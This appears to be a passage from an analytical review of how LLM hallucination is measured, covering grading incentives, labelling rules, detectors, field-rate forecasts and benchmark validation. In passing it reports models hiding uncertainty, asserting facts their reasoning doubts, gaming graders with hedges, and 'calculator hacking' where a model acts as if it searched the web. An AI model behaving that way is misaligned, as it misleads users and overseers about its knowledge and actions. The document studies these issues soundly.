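*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that ordinary grading favours guessing, but says this worsens an existing problem. It argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination however researchers grade the answers. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions, did calculations, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

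That program would make a poor chatbot, but it shows that a limit on what a model can know leads to a false answer only if the model answers anyway. To decline at the right moments, a model needs some indication that it doesn't know, and whether models have one is disputed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* maintains that they lack mechanisms for estimating this. If so, penalties for false answers would mostly make models decline more often, including on many questions they would have answered correctly.

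Some evidence counts against the strong form of this claim. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good responses. So the model had usable information about its own errors, at least when it was given the options. An open question about a date may be harder, since there are no options to compare.

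Developers could also change the rewards used in training without waiting for leaderboards to change. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how rewarding only correctness can worsen calibration and increase wrong answers on other kinds of problem. In its alternative, the model also states its confidence, and the reward includes a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.01 if it stated 10%. The paper reports gains in accuracy and calibration.

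This is decent evidence that incentives matter, but these rewards act on the model directly, whereas a benchmark affects a model only if its developers respond to the score. Even so, a developer who trained a more candid model this way could score worse on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so there is still a case for changing the tests.

### AA-Omniscience under three denominators

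AA-Omniscience's index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Jackson and colleagues don't mention this penalty in the prompt; they only tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A model that answers whenever it is at least 30% confident and one that answers only at 80% could both be following this instruction, so some of the difference between their scores may come from how they interpret it.

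Hallucination rates also depend on how graders treat hedged answers. In one of the grading examples, a model says it isn't aware of who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet", and the grader must mark this as not attempted. A model that opened every reply with "I don't know, but it could be" would therefore get a hallucination rate of 0%, even if every name that followed was false. Kalai and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own proposal, describing the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" as a "false trichotomy".

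Jackson and colleagues worry about a different loophole. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. It isn't obvious that anything needs fixing, though. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, then on those questions most of the models were worse than no model at all. (No real model came close to declining everything. The highest refusal rate was 58%.)

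The published figures are detailed enough to compare rates with different denominators. For two models from the 2025 launch, the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate. For Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis's current version, it is the accuracy of 79% minus the index of 67, because the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

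| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (current version) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

Haiku's and GPT-5's definite answers were false about equally often, but Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as the more reliable type of model and recommend such models for work with search tools, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can look it up. That is a good reason to use their formula when choosing a model for such work. Someone without a search tool who has just received an answer from Haiku needs to know how often its definite answers are false, which the last column shows.

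Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Haiku, even though far fewer of its answers are false. The two models faced different versions of the test, but that can't explain why their order reverses between the last two columns. Very small models can also do well on the rate alone. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and before the October revision, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first with 1%. A small model that got 5% of the questions right and had a rate of 8% would still give about three false answers for every two correct ones.

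In the 2025 results, larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. This is some discriminant evidence that the rate measures more than general knowledge. Part of the pattern could be an arithmetic effect, though, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left in the rate's denominator.

### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues think researchers should exclude admitted ignorance from their definitions of hallucination, and found that most don't. Their October 2026 audit covered 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, however tentative, 21% as a lack of support in a given text, and 4% as inconsistency within a response. Only 23% treat detecting hallucinations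 and estimating uncertainty as different tasks.

They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers before telling them about the new categories. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did. The feature respondents most often considered important, chosen by 19, was whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or misapplies it. People who answer a survey about definitions probably care about them more than most. The sample is also small, though chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 23 and 4.

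The audit's categories are rather coarse. The audit lists *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error as hallucination, although *HalluLens* explicitly separates the two. One doubtful entry doesn't overturn the result, but the percentages depend on such judgments.

For their own labels, Kim and colleagues use the rewording test that separates semantic illusions from confabulations, with five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Their full rule, which applies to any question that the model hasn't answered correctly, adds a third label for admitted doubt:

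- **Semantic illusion**, if the model gives the correct answer to at least one version.
- **Expressed uncertainty**, if it never gives the correct answer but admits doubt on at least one version.
- **Confabulation**, if it gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt every time.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. "Confident" here means that the model doesn't say it is unsure. When the researchers also asked for a numerical confidence, models mostly gave high numbers for wrong answers and numbers near zero when they declined to answer, so the numbers added little to what the wording already showed.

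The typical semantic illusion is not very convincing evidence that the model can reach the correct answer. For half of these questions, Gemma answered at most 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama at most 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't make the correct answer more likely on average, so hidden hints probably don't explain the correct answers, but luck could. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible years has a 40% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten independent tries, and a 79% chance in 30. Repeated answers from one model aren't independent, so the real figures would be lower. Researchers could test for luck by checking whether the correct year comes up more often than particular wrong years.

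### What one extra instruction does

Kim and colleagues labelled the questions using three instructions that ask only for an answer, and again with a fourth instruction added. The fourth asks for the most likely answer but tells the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, adding the fourth instruction cut confabulations from 36% of the questions to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

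The models may still be making confident errors, because under the formal rule a single "I don't know" removes a question from the confabulations. With ten paraphrases and five settings, the extra instruction gives the model 50 more chances to say it. A model could repeat a false date in 49 of those answers, say "I don't know" once, and get the label "expressed uncertainty".

The rule also fits badly with the definition it is meant to implement. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect *response*, but the rule labels a *question*, using the responses to all its versions. Suppose the Velmora library opened in 1911:

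| Reply to the original question | Replies to the rewordings | Label | Hallucination under the rule? | Confident false reply to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | always "1912" | confabulation | yes | yes |
| "1912" | "1911" once | semantic illusion | yes | yes |
| "1912" | "I don't know" once, never "1911" | expressed uncertainty | no | yes |
| "I don't know" | "1911" once | semantic illusion | yes | no |

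The rule and the definition disagree in the last two rows. (In words, the paper describes a semantic illusion as a case where the model answers the original question incorrectly, which might exclude the last row. The formula requires only that the reply isn't correct.)

The case in the third row seems to be common. Without the extra instruction, a confabulation is a question to which the model gave a confident false answer every time, including the first. Adding an instruction can't turn a semantic illusion into expressed uncertainty, because a question with even one correct answer keeps its label. So at most 2 of the 32 percentage points of expressed uncertainty existed before the instruction was added, and at least 30 must come from former confabulations. If Kim and colleagues applied the rule as written to the same original answers, over 90% of the questions labelled "expressed uncertainty"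 under the longer set of instructions first received a confident false answer.

Two separate labels would avoid this. One could record whether the original reply was a confident falsehood, and the other how the model responded when the tester reworded the question. The third row would then describe a model that asserts a false date but admits its ignorance when invited to. Stated confidence thresholds should be able to correct that behaviour.

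### Which errors do the detectors miss?

For their re-evaluation of 14 methods, Kim and colleagues put short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and asked the methods' own authors to run the experiments. Seven of the detectors estimate the model's uncertainty, and these are their average results, with and without the invitation to say "I don't know":

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
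|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score, without invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Suspicion score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Share missed, without invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors scored expressed uncertainty highest under both sets of instructions. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they don't consider admitted ignorance hallucination, and they warn that a detector could look good just by flagging it. The warning is sensible, but these figures support it less than they seem to. Without the invitation, the category contains only 2% of the questions. With it, the category consists mostly of questions that the model first answered with a confident falsehood. Users would want a detector to flag such answers, because they are false claims about which the model is unsure.

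The invitation shouldn't have made the detectors any worse, because they worked from the original questions in both cases. Weighted by category size, the overall miss rate was 34.8% both with and without the invitation. The miss rate for confabulations rose from 34.2% to 50.4% because that category lost nearly all its members and kept the ones that were hardest to detect.

That small group may still be important, because it consists of false answers that the model gives under every wording and never expresses doubt about, even when invited to, so nothing in its responses warns the reader. But the 50.4% is an average over seven detectors whose results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to any particular detector.

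The correction results are more stable. Methods that use uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but less than 4% of the confabulations, with or without the invitation. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

This gap might be circular, since the labels depend on whether rewording helps. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, never the rewordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything, such as those that change how the model chooses its words or that use its internal state. This is a good answer to the charge that the labels guarantee the result. The labels and the result are still indirectly related, because a model that gets one rewording in six right is already closer to the correct answer than a model that never does, and almost any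 intervention should help it more. A label for accessible knowledge ought to predict that. The reply concerns only illusions and confabulations, though, and doesn't address the questions that a single "I don't know" reclassifies.

### Do geometric detectors respond to falsehood?

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers. Some detectors measure the geometry of these lists, such as how widely they spread out, and treat unusual values as signs of hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such measures respond to false statements or to something else that people also call hallucination.

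The researchers began with correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting words, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then altered these answers in five ways: changing the number, inserting a word such as "probably", pairing the answer with a different question, repeating it with conflicting numbers, or cutting it off early. They ran each version through Llama 3.1 8B and calculated three measures from the model's internal state. The hidden score and matrix entropy both reflect how spread out the representations are, and the attention score reflects how strongly each part of the text attends to itself.

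These are the AUROC values for the most severe version of each alteration, with all three subjects mixed together:

| | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Probably" or "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting repetitions | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

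All three measures are barely better than chance at detecting false numbers, and slightly better at detecting hedged answers. This dataset counts a correct answer with "probably" in front of it as a hallucination, which is nearly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues recommend. A developer who relied on these measures might penalise a model more for expressing doubt than for being wrong.

They respond much more strongly to irrelevance, even though an irrelevant answer can be true, as when a user asks for a historical date and is told "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". For conflicting repetitions, matrix entropy perfectly separates the incoherent answers from the correct ones, while the other two measures almost always rate the incoherent answers as sounder. A benchmark that puts all these problems under one label could therefore make any of the three measures look excellent or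 useless, depending on the mix of problems.

The measures do better on false numbers within a single subject. The best reaches 0.92 for multiplication, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. Mixing the subjects hides this, because the measures' values differ more between subjects than between true and false answers. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, since Yeats and colleagues report the best result from any of the model's 32 layers.

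They recovered much of the signal by creating six neighbours for each answer, adding or subtracting 1, 2 and 5, and measuring how far the original stood out from them. On the mixed subjects, this raised the AUROC for the smallest errors to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. This comparison should also reduce the influence of hedging, because an answer containing "probably" is compared only with others that contain it. However, the reported gains are for false numbers alone.

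The method is easy to apply to numbers, but for a question about who founded the Velmora library, someone would have to choose plausible wrong names. The experiment also has the usual limitation of planted errors, which is that if the model had invented a false date itself, the comparison might favour that date over the true one.

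## Do benchmark scores predict hallucination in ordinary use?

Even if a benchmark's labelling rule is perfect, its score may be a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates at the Velmora library's front desk, because visitors don't ask the benchmark's questions. Researchers call ordinary use "in the wild", but that phrase is vague until we specify a target population: who uses the model, what they ask, which tools the model has, and what depends on the answers.

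Let $x$ be a situation of this kind, $P(x)$ how often it occurs in the population, and $e(x)$ the chance that the model's reply contains a hallucination under some agreed definition. The field rate is

$$F=\sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

A benchmark replaces $P(x)$, the mix of situations in ordinary use, with its own mix, $Q(x)$. Its hallucination rate will match the rate in ordinary use, apart from sampling error, if the designer draws prompts at random from those situations and gives the model the same tools it has there. Otherwise, any match would be a coincidence. Errors can be weighted by their stakes, because a wrong dosage could do much more harm than a wrong opening time.

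Even a sample of real traffic can leave out many kinds of ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data. A law firm that uploads contracts through a business account would be excluded both for its account type and for the attached files.

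### Hard questions, short answers and no search

Designers have a good reason to prefer hard questions, since a test that every model passes can't separate them. But this choice raises the measured rate, and it can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose visitors ask 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| False answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 1% | 5% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 40% |
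| All 1,000 questions | 6.9% | 8.5% |

A benchmark made up of the hard questions would favour model B, but visitors would get fewer false answers from model A.

Choosing questions that a particular model got wrong also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, and half of each model's failures are on the same prompts. The new model will then fail on only 50% of the prompts the old model failed, so it will look much better even though the two are equally reliable. Running the old model on those prompts again reduces this bias only if its original failures were partly due to chance.

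OpenAI now tests new models on conversations that users of its earlier models flagged for factual errors. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on tests of that model, OpenAI warns that it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production, and that they should not be read as production rates. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that difference could be a selection effect, depending on which models' errors supplied the conversations. The set also includes only conversations in which users noticed an error.

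Short-answer tests differ from ordinary use in two ways that have opposite effects on errors. Each SimpleQA question calls for one fact, which the model has to recall, guess or decline to give. A model asked for a history of Velmora can choose which facts to include and leave out the ones it is unsure of, which should lower the share of false claims. But a long reply contains more claims, so it has more chances to include at least one error.

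The second effect was large for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in user-flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply. For example, if a hypothetical model makes eight claims per reply and each has an independent 6.5% chance of being wrong, about 42% of its replies will contain an error. With ten claims at 5% each, about 40% will. The error rate per claim falls by 23%, but the error rate per reply falls by less than 4%.

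Taking away search tools usually raises the hallucination rate, since models that can search answer nearly all of the cleaned-up SimpleQA questions correctly. It also changes what the test measures, because a false date from a model without search suggests that it failed to recall something, while a model with search may have chosen a bad source or misread a good one.

### Do different tests rank models the same way?

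The most useful published comparison covers four of OpenAI's own models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gives their SimpleQA results without web access and also tests them, with browsing on, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. For the traffic test, a judge model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims with any error and the share of replies with at least one major error:

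| Model | SimpleQA: wrong answers | Traffic: wrong claims | Traffic: replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The model with the best SimpleQA score was also the best on real prompts. The scores were much less useful for choosing between o3 and gpt-5-main, which practically tied on SimpleQA even though o3 gave nearly twice as many replies with a major error on real prompts. The order of o3 and GPT-4o also reverses in the last column, but the gap there is small enough that it could be noise.

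SimpleQA also understated the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The newer model gave 13% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, but in user traffic it made 65% fewer wrong claims and gave 78% fewer replies with a major error.

The browsing allowed in the traffic test can't fully explain this result. OpenAI also used prompts from LongFact and FActScore, two public tests that ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. On these, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse. The length and openness of the answers may therefore matter more than search. OpenAI had also focused training especially on complex, open-ended factual prompts, so we'd expect the largest gains there.

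The traffic labels also have weaknesses. People who independently checked claims extracted by the judge agreed with it 75% of the time, though OpenAI found on inspection that the judge tended to be better at spotting real errors. Whether 75% is good depends on how often they would agree by chance, which is 82% of the time if the judge and the human checkers each accept 90% of the claims and 50% if each accepts half.

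Two tests may disagree because one is flawed or because they measure different things. A summary-faithfulness leaderboard tests whether a model stays within a document it is given, while a closed-book test such as SimpleQA tests what the model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. A model that recalls few facts but copies carefully could do very well on the leaderboard and badly on SimpleQA, and both results would be correct.

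Researchers can check whether noise explains a disagreement by splitting each test into random halves and seeing how well the halves agree. If $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests and $\rho$ is the correlation between the attributes they measure, the correlation we should observe is roughly

$$r_{12}=\rho\sqrt{r_{11}r_{22}}.$$

Two tests of the same attribute with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.4 would imply that $\rho$, the correlation after correcting for noise, is only about 0.47, so noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement. Either the tests measure different attributes or at least one has a consistent bias, such as a judge that penalises long answers. Researchers could separate these possibilities by labelling both sets of answers with the same careful human procedure and checking whether the disagreement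 remains.

### Rates on real traffic

Real prompts avoid some of these problems, but the rate still varies between tests. In the GPT-5 card, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its replies had a major error. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking rates of 1.1% and 7.3%, again on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. The rate for claims had fallen by three quarters, while the rate for replies had risen by half. A change in the prompts, the judge or the model version could be responsible. In the later test, both measures ranked GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same order, with GPT-5.2 best.

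Williams and colleagues tried to forecast, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave in real use. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. A judge model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and they later applied the same judge to real traffic.

They compared this method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which come from production conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the replayed traffic did so in 12. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties, because neither model produced extremist content in response to them. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes,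 the gap narrowed, with the difficult prompts correct in 16 and the replayed traffic in 20.

That comparison covers disallowed content such as hate speech, not hallucination. It still gives some reason for caution about the user-flagged conversations, which OpenAI also selects because earlier models failed on them.

For the two categories closest to hallucination, replaying traffic forecast the rate poorly. These are the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

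| | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |

In both cases, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The labels are also uncertain. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that the judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise, meaning more of its flags are mistaken.

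A reply counts as containing "fabricated facts" here only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. Under this unusually narrow definition, a model that writes "1912" for the Velmora library without any sign of doubt in its reasoning hasn't fabricated a fact, though the visitor still gets the wrong date. We therefore can't conclude that hallucination has nearly disappeared by comparing 322 per 100,000, or about 0.3%, with the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies that had a major error.

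OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally can't see private conversations, so the best evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) describes two public collections that researchers can use instead, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million real conversations. It also introduces AuthenHallu, which it presents as the first hallucination-detection benchmark built entirely from such conversations.

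Public conversations appear to be a usable but weaker substitute for recent private traffic. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the forecasts with real rates. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. An error that large would obscure most of the differences developers announce between models, but the forecasts could still reveal a tenfold increase.

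### A medical exam checked against hospital records

Medicine allows a more direct test of whether a benchmark predicts performance elsewhere, because hospitals record what doctors decided about real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark designers should use these records to validate their tests. It found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks based on medical exams.

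Their main experiment concerns MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they took the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer and found ten patient notes in which a physician had recorded it in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and on the matching cases:

| Model | MedQA questions | Real cases | Real cases, where the MedQA answer was right |
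|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Of the seven models, Llama 3 ranked sixth on the exam and first on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but the figures in the table give about −0.06, which is close to zero. Excluding GPT-4, which often failed to respond to the real notes, raises the correlation only to about 0.18. A hospital that chose among these models by exam score would have chosen badly, though seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

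The last column is more encouraging than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They say that models do little better on real cases where they answered the exam question correctly than they do overall. This holds for GPT-4 but not for Biomerge, which got 49% of the cases right where it had answered the exam question correctly. Its overall figure of 36% implies only about 19% where it hadn't. So for some models, exam results help show which conditions the model handles well, even though they couldn't identify the best model.

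The researchers also found that MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than real practice, and that its case descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of irrelevant detail. The answer options also help the models, since every model did worse when the researchers added more options.

This study measures accuracy, so a model would lose the point whether it invented a diagnosis or declined to give one. Matching cases by the correct answer is also crude, as Alaa and colleagues admit, because two patients with the same diagnosis can be very different. But researchers could quite easily adapt the design to hallucination by matching each benchmark question with real user questions about the same facts and comparing the rates of false assertion.

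### What users notice

Researchers can also study ordinary use by asking users. In the System Hallucination Scale, from Müller and colleagues, users rate ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement is "The response was factually reliable", and another is about the model presenting false information confidently. The statements form five pairs, each with one positive and one negative statement, covering accuracy, sources, logic, deceptiveness and response to correction. If $p$ is the rating of the positive statement and $n$ the rating of the negative one, the score for the pair is $(p-n)/4$. The overall score is the average of the five pair scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

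Müller and colleagues had 193 people each try two of five chatbots, which gave 386 evaluations. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about things they knew or could check and others designed as traps, such as a request to describe the career of a nonexistent chemist. Participants rated the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and only 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation. The ten ratings mostly rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.87), but this could be because each reflected the same general impression. The trap prompts also made a high alpha easier to reach by increasing the variation between sessions.

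Müller and colleagues make clear that their scale measures *perceived reliability*, not an error rate. If a visitor doesn't know when the Velmora library opened and the chatbot confidently says 1912, the visitor may give it top marks for accuracy. Adding citations could raise the score without making the answers more accurate, since few people open the links. The researchers didn't check whether any response was true, and they haven't compared their scores with an objective measure of hallucination.

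Perceived reliability still matters, because an error does most of its harm when nobody notices it. Suppose one model gives false answers 10% of the time and users catch half of them, while another gives false answers 6% of the time and users catch none. The second model has the lower error rate, but its users miss more false answers (6% of all answers, against 5% for the first). To measure unnoticed errors, researchers would need to ask users which claims they believed and then check those claims.

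### Can a benchmark get the order right and the level wrong?

A defender of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this and reply that nobody needs to know how often a model hallucinates, and that a benchmark is useful if the model with the lower score also hallucinates less in use. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks researchers who defend benchmarks often mean this, and that critics are usually attacking something else. A benchmark serves as a *compass* when a developer uses it to tell which of two models is better, and as a *certificate* when it shows outsiders that a model is good enough to use.

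Koyejo's best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo treats this as proof that a benchmark can show which models are better, but not that benchmarks generally do. The new photographs came from the same kind of source as the old ones, and the ranking may change if some developers train specifically for the test or if all the models score near the maximum.

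Moving from a hallucination benchmark to ordinary use changes much more than switching to a new set of similar questions. Evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly for ordinary use would be a set of models from several developers that keep roughly the same order on the benchmark and in the target population. The GPT-5 comparison provides a little such evidence, but its result is mixed and all four models come from one company. The medical comparison is a reason for caution from a related field. OpenAI has found that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on its other internal health tests better than gains on older versions did, but this doesn't show that they predict gains in ordinary use.

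A certificate needs a predicted rate for a named population, a margin of error, and a check after release that the real rate fell within that margin. It also needs separate results for the questions where a false answer would do the most harm. Williams and colleagues' forecasts come closest, but their largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. That error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Koyejo points out that mistakes are also more serious with a certificate than with a compass, because the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement, rather than on a developer who wastes some training.

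The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that hallucination scores can rank models consistently even when the reported rates are unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 12.2%. Within hours the figures changed to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to the original values. Astra had the lower rate throughout, but Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original version and 4.7 times in the revised one.

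OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups. That variation is small for a score of 80% but as large as Astra's entire rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 400 items, the standard error of a 4.2% rate would be about one percentage point, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.2. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than sampling noise.

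## How should a score be validated before anyone relies on it?

Suppose the Velmora library wants a chatbot for its front desk, and a supplier recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had the highest score of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested on SimpleQA Verified in 2025. The library has to make several inferences to justify the purchase from that score, and any of them could be wrong.

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* puts the inferential account of validity into practice by recommending that each inference be written out with its assumptions and then judged for plausibility. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical teachers, describes the usual chain of four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance in the test setting generally, from there to real life, and from real life to a decision. According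 to *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, Kane uses five inferences for theoretical constructs. Four are enough here, with hallucination as the third link.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

SimpleQA had other faults besides wrong reference answers. Its question writers often wrote many similar questions, and 119 of the 4,326 are about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of the answers are dates, so a model that is bad at dates scores lower than it should. Haas and colleagues kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies may use their pages, which left 1,218 questions.

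Haas and colleagues compared the reference answers with the sources, and with the answers of models that could search the web, only at this stage. They removed another 145 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected others where they could. That 12% is four times the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. Selection probably explains part of the gap. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and a wrong reference answer makes every well-informed model look wrong. Their last step would concentrate any remaining faults in the same way, because it discarded questions that all the leading models got right, to leave exactly 1,000.

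The benchmark is still in use in late 2026, but two different tests now share its name. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists the original. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, changed the prompt on 27 August 2026 to tell models that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Epoch now reports only the share of correct answers and has retired its old scores. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch re-evaluated, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% with the new prompt. The new scores should be a cleaner measure of recall, but they can't measure a model's tendency to bluff, because the prompt encourages guessing.

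### From answers to a score

The first inference assumes that the grader, a judge model, labels nearly all responses correctly. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that the original grader had labelled and disagreed with two of the labels. In a separate check, the grader rejected 56 of 1,000 answers written by a person, and 15 of the rejected answers were right.

To revise the grader's instructions, Haas and colleagues had the old grader label each response ten times, then read the responses on which its labels varied most. This is a good way to find confusing cases, but it doesn't measure how often the grader is wrong, because a grader can give the same wrong label all ten times. They report no error rate for the revised grader or for the final reference answers, so the evidence for this step is incomplete.

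The score also depends on which answers count as correct. When Haas and colleagues gave numerical references an acceptable range, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The new rule accepts 2,111,532, which seems fair, but it also accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

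### From the score to similar questions

The library might next assume that Gemini would do about as well on other questions of this kind. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of such questions, a score of 55% would have a margin of error of about three points. GPT-5 (50.9%) and o3 (51.6%) would then be too close to tell apart. Removing near-duplicates makes this margin more believable, since 119 questions about Colombian municipalities provide much less evidence than 119 unrelated questions.

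The questions aren't a random sample, and the way they were selected may have favoured some models. Average scores on the old and new versions were almost the same, but GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse on the new one, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model helped select the questions. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because an earlier Gemini model also helped and the newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed.

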